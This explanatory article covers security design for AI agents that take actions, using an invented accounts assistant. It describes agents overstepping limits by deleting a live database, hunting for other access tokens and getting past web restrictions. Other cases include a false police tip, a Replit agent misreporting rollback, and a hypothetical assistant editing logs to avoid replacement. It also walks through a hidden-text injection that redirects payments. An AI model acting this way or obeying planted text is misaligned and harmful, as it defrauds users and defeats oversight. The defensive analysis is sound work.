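# Trust boundaries, human approval and replaceable models in AI agent systems that take actions

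## How an AI agent system turns a request into an action

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent can itself send an email, delete a file or pay a bill. The model only turns text into more text, and the software around it determines whether that text results in an action such as a bank transfer.

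Many of the safety questions about agents concern the software around the model. One is where to put trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts with different authority and must be checked. Another is which actions should wait for a person's approval. A third, as much commercial as technical, is whether a company can switch to another supplier's model without rebuilding or re-securing everything else, and whether being able to switch makes the system any safer.

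One example is an AI accounts assistant that reads email from suppliers, looks up invoices, updates suppliers' bank details and makes payments for a mid-sized company. A clerk types "Pay the supplier invoices that fall due this week" and turns to other work.

### The parts and what they hold

Most agent systems contain something like the following parts, although products divide the work differently and use different names. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the orchestrator a "harness".

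| Part | What it does | What it holds in the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns a prompt into either an answer or a request to use a tool | Nothing from one call to the next, beyond what training left in it |
| Orchestrator | Runs the loop, builds each prompt and passes work between model and tools | The clerk's request, the list of tools, the steps so far |
| Router | Forwards each prompt to a chosen model | Access keys for the model providers, and every prompt that passes through |
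| Plugins | Add tools, each with a name and a description that the model can read | Tools for email, invoices, supplier records and payments |
| Executor | Carries out the action | The credentials for the mailbox, the database and the bank |
| Memory | Stores information for later steps or later tasks | Notes such as "Hartley Print invoices on the first of the month" |

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside systems accept as proof of authority. The bank's computers check only the login that arrives with a payment order, not how the order originated, so they treat an order caused by a model's error the same as one a careful clerk typed. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends giving every agent its own identity, separate from the user's. If the assistant pays suppliers under the clerk's name, nobody can later tell from the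 bank's records which of the two made a payment, or revoke the assistant's access without also revoking the clerk's.

The simplest way to build an agent is to put everything in one container, a self-contained package of running software. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out that this puts the agent and the code it runs beside the credentials, and that the whole task is lost if the container crashes. Anthropic's hosted product, Managed Agents, runs the orchestrator and the generated code separately, keeps the code away from the credentials, and records every model call, tool call and result in a log that allows only additions. An engineer can rebuild the whole run from that log.

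Routers are optional, and many small systems don't have one. A router lets the orchestrator reach many models through a single connection. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, used one router, OpenRouter, to reach 13 models from six providers.

Memory includes both the record of the current task, which the orchestrator keeps anyway, and a store of notes that outlasts the task. A sentence from a supplier's email in March can be saved in that store and turn up in a prompt in June.

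### The loop, step by step

OpenAI has described the loop inside Codex, its coding agent, and the same pattern fits the accounts assistant:

1. The orchestrator assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The router forwards the prompt to a model.
3. The model returns a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to use with it, for example a search for invoices due by Friday. At this stage it is only text, and nothing has happened.
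4. The orchestrator passes the call on, and the executor runs the search with its own database login.
5. The result, say four invoices, goes back to the orchestrator, which appends it to the prompt.
6. The model receives the whole of the longer prompt and proposes the next call, perhaps to open an email about one of the invoices, and later to make a payment.

The loop ends when the model returns a message for the clerk instead of another tool call. A call to pay a £40,000 invoice takes the same route through the system as a call to search for one, and the executor handles both the same way unless someone has programmed it to treat them differently.

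The prompt grows with every turn, but a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. OpenAI notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. That could exhaust the window, so the agent software must also manage the space. Although its role is clerical, the orchestrator can therefore affect what the model proposes. If it shortens the record of a long task and drops the clerk's remark that one supplier is in dispute, the model will propose payments as though she had never made it.

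Orchestrators also accumulate workarounds for the behavior of particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. The company's engineers added resets to the orchestrator to compensate, but warn that the assumptions behind such workarounds become outdated as models improve.

### Prompt injection

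Outsiders can attack the system at step 5, when the model receives the clerk's request and the supplier's email in one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *AgentDojo* (2024) that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the model reads to make the model follow them.

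Suppose an email arrives that appears to come from Hartley Print, with a genuine-looking invoice attached. The sender has hidden a paragraph below the signature in white text on a white background. It tells any assistant processing the mailbox that Hartley Print has changed banks, that it must update the supplier record to the account number provided before paying anything, and that it need not mention this in its summary. The email tool returns the full text, including the hidden paragraph. If the model treats that paragraph as an instruction, it proposes a call to change the bank details, and the executor makes the change with a valid login. The next call pays the invoice to the new account, and the clerk reads in the summary that Hartley Print has been paid.

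The attack involves no stolen password and no malfunction in the ordinary sense. Fraudsters have long sent similar letters to human clerks, and some clerks pay. But a clerk knows that a letter from a supplier is not an order from her manager, however it is worded, while the model has to infer that difference from the text. The planted paragraph also tells the agent that the attacker's task must come before the user's, a method that Debenedetti and colleagues found effective in early trials.

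The AgentDojo benchmark tests an agent on ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. The first version had 97 tasks. As the agent works, it encounters planted text containing instructions that serve an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a December bill, and the planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to someone else. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulation to count how often the agent completed the user's task and how often the attacker succeeded. The benchmark had 629 pairings of task and attack in 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900.

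### Four causes of harmful actions

Attackers cause only some of the dangerous actions that agents take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and by default it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file.

The first item on the list is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants and works towards it but goes further than the user would allow. In one logged case, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for different work. Similarly, an accounts assistant might send a payment in two halves after the bank refused it for being above its limit. Anthropic finds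 this behaviour hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning behind it and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch of the code for its own. In a similar case from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A company that buys from both Hartley Print and Hartley Printing Supplies can expect an agent that handles its accounts to confuse the two sooner or later.

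The third is prompt injection. In Anthropic's example, a file contains instructions for the agent to send the project's settings file, where developers often keep passwords, to a web address "for validation".

The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. According to the post, Anthropic was not seeing this in practice at the time. Case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers describe how such a model could work against its user's instructions to protect another model or influence the result of an evaluation. The researchers' earlier work found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in invented scenarios, though Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. For example, a misaligned accounts assistant might edit its payment log so that the company using it would not replace it after an audit.

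Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is right for the executor, since a request to pay the wrong account is equally harmful whatever produced it. Earlier in the process, different causes need different defences. A filter that scans incoming email for planted instructions will do nothing about an overeager agent, and a clearer request from the clerk gives little protection against an attacker's later instructions. This is a good reason to put at least one check at the point of action, where it does not depend on guessing the cause correctly.

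### Two cases outside the laboratory

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's own posts, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the project was under a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked at empty query results. It also told him that he could not roll the database back, but he was able to recover the data.

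The confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an account of its own motives in the same way as any other text, and this agent had been mistaken about the rollback. Replit's fix is more informative. In a post that NDTV reproduced, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, that this should never be possible, and that the company had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Until then, it seems, the agent could reach the live data, and the freeze was only an instruction that the model might or might not follow.

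The other case is a set of incidents involving Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

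One incident fits that description badly, because it involved no attacker and hardly any restriction to work around. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The browsing tool would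 submit whatever the model composed.

The tip did no great damage. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. Finding such events afterwards takes a lot of work, even for the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four episodes that were more serious, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the four episodes. The fourth came to light in August, among transcripts that the search had missed, and the company then expanded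 the search to about 481 million transcripts.

After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower measure inside the loop, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

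## Trust boundaries and trust zones

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that differ in authority or reliability, and where the system must check them. A trust zone is a group of components that have the same authority and that the designer assumes will fail or be compromised together. Two programs on different machines can therefore belong to the same zone. If anyone who takes over the orchestrator can also rewrite the assistant's memory, the memory is no more trustworthy than the orchestrator.

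MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross the line. A program violates the boundary when it mixes both kinds of data in one structure or message, which makes programmers lose track of which data they have validated.

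By that definition, every agent's prompt is a violation because it puts the clerk's request and the supplier's email in a single message. The orchestrator can't avoid this, since the model needs both to do the job. A check therefore has to come later, when the model's output becomes a request to take an action.

### Safeguards that are not trust boundaries

A sandbox limits what a process can read, write or contact, and the operating system or network enforces those limits regardless of what the model writes. Engineers often use a sandbox to enforce part of a trust boundary, but it only restricts access to files and network addresses. If the accounts assistant is allowed to contact the bank, its sandbox will let through a payment to a fraudster as well as one to Hartley Print. A separate check has to compare the payee with the supplier record.

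A network perimeter separates the computers inside an organisation from those outside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, explained that the usual defence, a barrier around a computer and all its users, worked as long as everyone inside had the same clearance but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate login. A supplier's email gets through a perimeter in much the same way, because the company wants to receive it. Perimeters between agents have a similar weakness. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends sorting agents into tiers, such as public, internal and privileged, and separating the tiers on the network. It adds that separation alone does not verify who is calling, so an agent that can reach another could still give it orders.

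A content filter estimates whether a piece of text is hostile. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). At a trust boundary the wording makes no difference, so an email from a supplier cannot authorise a change of bank details, however innocent it looks. Filters are still useful for flagging suspicious text, and NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* sensibly proposes that a risk score may tighten the controls on an agent but must never give it more access.

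The system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions, is also text in the model's input. NVIDIA classes prompts as "behavioral controls", which affect what an agent is likely to do, unlike infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. Replit's code freeze seems to have been a behavioral control.

### The older ideas behind them

Anderson proposed the reference monitor as a defence against malicious users. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. He required that it be tamper-proof, that every request go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

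Anderson then applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it did not enforce this limit while the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so some requests went unchecked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because Anderson considered its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many to test completely.

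Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) described the protected subsystem, a forerunner of the trust zone. A protected subsystem is a set of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated entry points. The first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, and two of them matter most for agents.

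Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. For example, an assistant that only looks up invoices should not have a bank login. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also shortens investigations when someone misuses a privilege, because there are fewer programs to examine.

Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose the clerk approved Hartley Print's bank account in March and somebody changed the account number in May. If the system relies on the March approval in June, it pays an account that nobody has approved.

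A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into using authority it received from another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, collected statistics on its own use. So that it could save them, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

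Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the billing information was lost. The user had no such permission, but the compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which purpose.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct until the engineers added the permission. A company can repeat this mistake by adding a payments plugin to an assistant that previously only sorted email. The email tool hasn't changed, but text from strangers can now lead to payments.

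His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. The compiler would have held one ticket for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. The user had no ticket for the billing file, so could not have passed one to the compiler. Likewise, an accounts assistant could receive a ticket to pay one invoice into one account, instead of a login that can pay anyone.

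David C argues that prompt injection is a confused deputy problem that engineers can't fully repair, as they could an ordinary one, because a language model is "inherently confusable". They can only make it less likely and limit the damage. He cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. While the assistant reads Hartley Print's email, it should be able to do only what Hartley Print could do, such as submit an invoice.

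Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from paying any bill that arrives by email, because a supplier has no authority to order a payment. That authority has to come from another source, such as a purchase order that matches the invoice.

### The accounts assistant in four zones

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a layer of ordinary code that decides whether an agent's proposed actions may go ahead. The paper divides the system around this layer into four trust zones, and the parts of the accounts assistant fit into them as follows.

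| Zone | Parts of the accounts assistant | What may leave the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Model, orchestrator, router, memory, the plugins' descriptions | Requests for an action, in a fixed format |
| Context | Login service that identifies the clerk, supplier and invoice records, the company's approved policies | Authenticated facts |
| Governance | Policy gate, record of its decisions | A decision to allow, refuse or ask a person |
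| Execution | Executor and its credentials, the plugins' working code, the screen where a person approves actions | Actions on outside systems, and results for the planner to treat as data |

Suppliers' emails come from outside all four zones. The mailbox tool brings them into the planner zone, which the design treats as untrusted from the start. Plugins belong to two zones because the model reads their descriptions and their code sends emails or payments.

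A request that leaves the planner zone has fields for the agent's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time. To pay Hartley Print, the assistant would have to fill in the invoice, the amount and the account, and cite a matching purchase order. The request has no field for the model's argument for paying, so repeating that argument more persuasively has no effect. The policy gate, whose code applies the company's written rules, takes the clerk's identity and the supplier's details from the context zone. The executor acts only on an explicit decision from the gate.

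The Hartley Print fraud took two calls, one to change the supplier's bank details and one to make the payment. The change of bank details did the harm, although the payment looks more dangerous. Once the false account number is in the supplier record, it belongs to the context zone, which the gate uses for reliable facts, so the payment matches the record. A change to the supplier record therefore needs at least as strict a check as a payment.

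Mohsenzadegan and colleagues put human approval systems in the execution zone with the tools. This is questionable because, if components in a zone fail together, an attacker who takes over the executor could also forge a person's approval. A company that relies on those approvals would do better to run the approval screen separately from the program that holds the bank login. The map also depends on some components being secure. The VeriWeave tests, which used synthetic cases, assumed that nobody had compromised the governance server, the identity service or the signing keys.

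### Hard cases

Long-term memory belongs outside the context zone, even though it sits on the company's own server, because the model writes the notes in it, sometimes from a stranger's email. If such an email gives a new account number for Hartley Print, the note that records it deserves no more trust than the email. A manager's written rules belong in a separate store that the model cannot change. Keeping them with the assistant's notes would mix trusted and untrusted data, which MITRE warns against.

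The same applies when a model summarises a hostile email. The summary comes from the company's own software and may be fluent and contain no visible command, but a fraudster may have determined its content. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes an early military system, ADEPT, that gave every output file the highest secrecy classification among its inputs. A similar rule applies to trust, except that a summary takes the status of its least trusted source. Provenance labels, which record where data came from, can keep that status attached to the summary.

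A tool's error message comes from the execution zone, where the company's own code runs, but part of its text may come from elsewhere. For example, a message that a payment has failed might include a reference written by the payee. Anthropic treats all tool output in Claude Code as a route by which hostile text can enter, and scans command output and replies from external tools as well as web pages. Even an accurate error message can lead to trouble. One agent searched for other access tokens after an authentication error, although being refused access does not give an agent permission to try another login.

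The last case is a settings file that limits payments to £10,000. Whether it belongs to the governance zone depends on who can edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way that a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on. If the assistant can edit the settings file, or run a script that edits it, it can raise its own limit, so the file belongs to the planner zone. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model approves or blocks actions, and Anthropic's default rules block the agent from modifying its own permission settings.

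### Why the model cannot be the boundary

Some companies might hope to do without all this by using a model that reliably refuses bad requests. The case against relying on the model in this way has four premises:

1. The check at a trust boundary has to hold whatever the untrusted side sends.
2. A model's output depends on its whole prompt, which includes text from the untrusted side.
3. Nothing inside the model forces it to treat that text only as data.
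4. Nobody can test a model thoroughly enough to show that no text would get past it.

If all four are true, the model does not meet the definition of a boundary. It may propose actions, but another component has to decide whether to allow them.

The claim that nothing forces the separation of instructions from data rests on how language models work. David C compares them with databases, where programmers can send a query and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to the user's instructions, or by marking the supplier's email as data, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent them.

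It is reasonable to demand a check that always holds when the rule is simple, even though ordinary software has bugs. A rule refusing payment to any account missing from the supplier record takes a few lines of code. A programmer can read them and work through every case, and no wording in an email will change the result. A language model is much harder to check because it is far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too big to test. NVIDIA concedes that enforcement by infrastructure is still not infallible and that the policy itself may be wrong.

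Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give another reason, that trust becomes circular when the component that proposes an action also certifies that it is allowed. Using a second model as the reviewer avoids this circularity. If the reviewer never sees the email, it is also less exposed to the attacker's text. For instance, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. Still, nobody can test a reviewer model completely, so how far to rely on it depends on its measured performance.

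### The objection that models now resist injection

Test results pose the most serious challenge to this argument. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm. The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters planted instructions, and did not share them with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The firm ran each scenario ten times, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex current on 17 July 2026.

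| Models | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with automated checks | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, with automated checks | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The figure for Claude with permission checks bypassed is the most relevant here because it shows how the models performed largely on their own. They followed planted text in roughly one attempt in 1,100. The objection is that a model that ignores planted text this consistently already acts as a boundary, so extra controls only get in the way.

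However, Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not on any of the models in the table. A real attacker can keep revising an email against the current model until it works. Nearly a fifth of the attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access, but the test did not measure how Opus 5 would perform against attacks designed for it.

Other tests suggest that the success rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 in a browser test without auto mode, and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, about a fifth of the Full Access figure from Trajectory Labs. In late August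 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). The attack worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the variant (Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

Even taken at face value, zero successes in 720 attempts on each model could be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of similar ones might contain an attack that works. Anderson went further, writing that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is simply unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill.

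In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

A better model would resolve some of these doubts, but the evaluation covers only planted instructions, which are one of the four causes of harmful actions. The other three, overeagerness, honest mistakes and misalignment, can cause harm without an attacker. For example, an assistant that ignores every planted instruction can still mistakenly pay Hartley Printing Supplies for work that Hartley Print did.

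Anthropic's announcement of auto mode describes a similar case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. According to Anthropic, the problem was that the role did not match the request, and a model immune to prompt injection could have made the same choice.

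## Separating the proposal, the permission and the execution

In a well-run accounts department, the clerk who enters a bill cannot also approve its payment. This rule is usually called separation of duties. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes it as an important mechanism in commercial systems, where keeping records accurate tends to matter more than keeping them secret.

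An agent system can divide the work in the same way between the model, the policy gate and the executor. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) adds an auditor that reviews the log. The paper also measures how much some of the parts contribute. The arrangement achieves little if agents can approve one another's requests.

### The path of one payment

Suppose Hartley Print's Dublin branch sends a genuine invoice for €4,200. The payment goes through five stages:

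1. The model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the operation, the invoice number, the payee, the account number, the amount and the currency.
2. The policy gate checks the form against the company's rules, and asks a manager if the rules require it.
3. If the answer is yes, the gate issues a credential that works for this payment only.
4. The executor checks that the credential matches the payment it is about to send, and that the invoice is still unpaid.
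5. The executor logs the approval, the payment and the bank's reference number.

Payment systems already use forms like this. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, sets out an internet standard for requesting narrowly defined permissions. A late draft, IETF's *oauth-rar* (2022), includes an example request for permission to transfer €123.50 to a named merchant, with separate fields for the amount, the currency and the payee. Such a permission works much like one of Hardy's tickets.

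UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, breaks the gate's decision into four checks. The program must be able to read the fields, the supplier and invoice must exist, the agent must be allowed to request such a payment, and a person must have approved exactly this payment if the rules call for it. Under the third check, if the company lets the assistant look up invoices but not pay them, the gate should refuse the €4,200 payment even though every field is correct.

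The slides also recommend checking the log against the outside world, because an agent's own report is not evidence, as the Replit case showed.

### Typed fields and shell commands

Many agents act by writing shell commands, lines of text that the operating system interprets. A gate that receives a command has to determine what it would do, but the same action can be written in many ways. A file's name can take several forms, and a harmless-looking command can start another program that does damage. A rule that searches for forbidden words will miss some of these cases.

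Typed fields remove most of the guesswork. In Jing's system, a typed request names an operation from a fixed list and gives the full path of each file, so the gate can check both against its rules without interpreting shell text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the model choose from a finite set of action types and that trusted code translate each approved choice into a call to the privileged tool, so the model never writes that call itself. The paper proves that no model output can then cause an action that the gate denies, provided the gate's code is correct and every action goes through it. Meeting those conditions is the hard part, since the conclusion follows almost directly from them.

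The gate also needs reliable information about what each tool does. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 74 tool definitions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 27 of them for high-risk tools. The researchers hid the tools inside generic wrappers. A gate that relied on a tool's name or description accepted all 27 high-risk tools, while one that relied on definitions it could authenticate rejected all 27 and still accepted the 47 harmless tools.

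### An approval for one exact payment

Suppose the manager approves the €4,200 payment, and someone changes the account number before the executor sends the money. If the system recorded only that she approved the invoice, the executor will pay the new account.

A safer system stores a digest with the approval. A digest is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. When the manager approves the form, the gate calculates a digest of the whole form, including the account number. The executor calculates the digest again just before paying. If the account number has changed since the approval, the two digests differ and the executor refuses to pay. The assistant then has to submit a new proposal, which shows the manager the new account number.

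The digest protects only what is in the form. If the form reads "pay Hartley Print €4,200" and the executor looks up the account only when it makes the payment, a fraudster can change the supplier record and the digest will still match. To prevent this, either the form has to include the account number or the executor has to confirm that the supplier record has not changed since the approval.

Both weaknesses have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that the vendors have fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after approval,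 such as the contents of an approved script, and the product still treated the approval as valid. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes the action permanent, because even a check made a moment earlier leaves time for something to change.

European payment law ties approvals to the details of the payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, requires the code that authorises an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either invalidates the code. This protects the order on its way to the bank, but it does not help if the account number changes before the executor asks for the code and nobody reads the payee's details.

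One approval may cover several payments, as when the clerk asks to pay all the invoices due this week. According to the European Banking Authority, the authentication code for a batch must be specific to the total and to the payees. Moving €1,000 from one supplier in the batch to another changes neither, so the company's own approval should also cover each amount.

An approval should work only once, or the agent could use a single approval from the manager to pay the same invoice every week. UT Austin's example approval expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number that the system accepts only once. *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, part of a security checklist for AI systems, also calls for single-use approvals, and for approval requests that show the full details of the action.

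Single-use credentials are not enough, however, because an honest agent can get a second one. Suppose the executor pays the €4,200 but the bank's confirmation never arrives. The assistant proposes the payment again, and a gate that records only used credentials issues a new one for the same approval. Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families in 10,152 trials with uncertain outcomes like this. The agents repeated the proposal in 39.8% of the trials, and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation was lost.

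They propose keeping a permanent record of each approval, covering the action, the person's decision and the number of times the action may happen. A repeated request then leads back to the existing record. The executor also sends the bank the same reference number on every attempt, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and return the earlier result. If the bank ignores that number, the company cannot rule out a double payment, because the executor cannot tell whether the first payment went through.

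### Refusing when something breaks

A gate can fail like any other program. Its rules file may be missing, or the disk that holds the log may be full. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires the gate to refuse the action whenever the rules are unavailable or the agent's identity is invalid. Otherwise an attacker could get past the gate by breaking it, and an ordinary outage would let actions through unchecked.

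The log needs the same treatment when it records which approvals have been used. Without the log, the executor can't distinguish a new approval from an old one. Jing found that the log silently lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight processes. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Some designers choose the opposite. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), if a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the action go ahead, so that faults in the gate do not block legitimate work. That is defensible when a wrong action does little harm. It is a poor choice for the accounts assistant, because a supplier can usually wait a day for its money, while a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. UT Austin applies the same reasoning to human approval, saying that the system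 must not treat silence as permission when nobody is available to approve an action.

It is hard to build a gate that always refuses when something fails. Jing broke parts of the system in 32 tests, for example by removing the rules or making the log unwritable, and reports that the system failed safely in 87.5% of them.

### How well the separation works

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, 31 attacks on approvals and the 32 deliberate faults. Jing ran them against eight variants of the system, ranging from one with no controls to the full design inside a sandbox.

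A separate experiment tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to be careful. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each then judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. A model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

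The 78.1% probably overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this measure, yet it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. A manager there to answer would have stopped some of those operations. But the same model took the words "please execute this" as authorisation, and an attacker can easily write them.

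The table shows the five variants that are easiest to compare. The attack figures cover 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could not have run on any system.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design, with typed requests, approvals and a log | 30.8% | 0% |
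| Full design, plus a check of the file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design, file check and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate and the rest of the design cut successful attacks by about two thirds. The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, since it is the only difference between the last two rows. It works on a different principle from the gate, because the operating system can identify which file a command tries to change however an attacker disguises the command.

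The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. The similar rates offer only limited reassurance, because the simulation had predicted success for five entirely different attacks. One of the attacks that did succeed deleted a decoy file outside the area where the agent was allowed to work.

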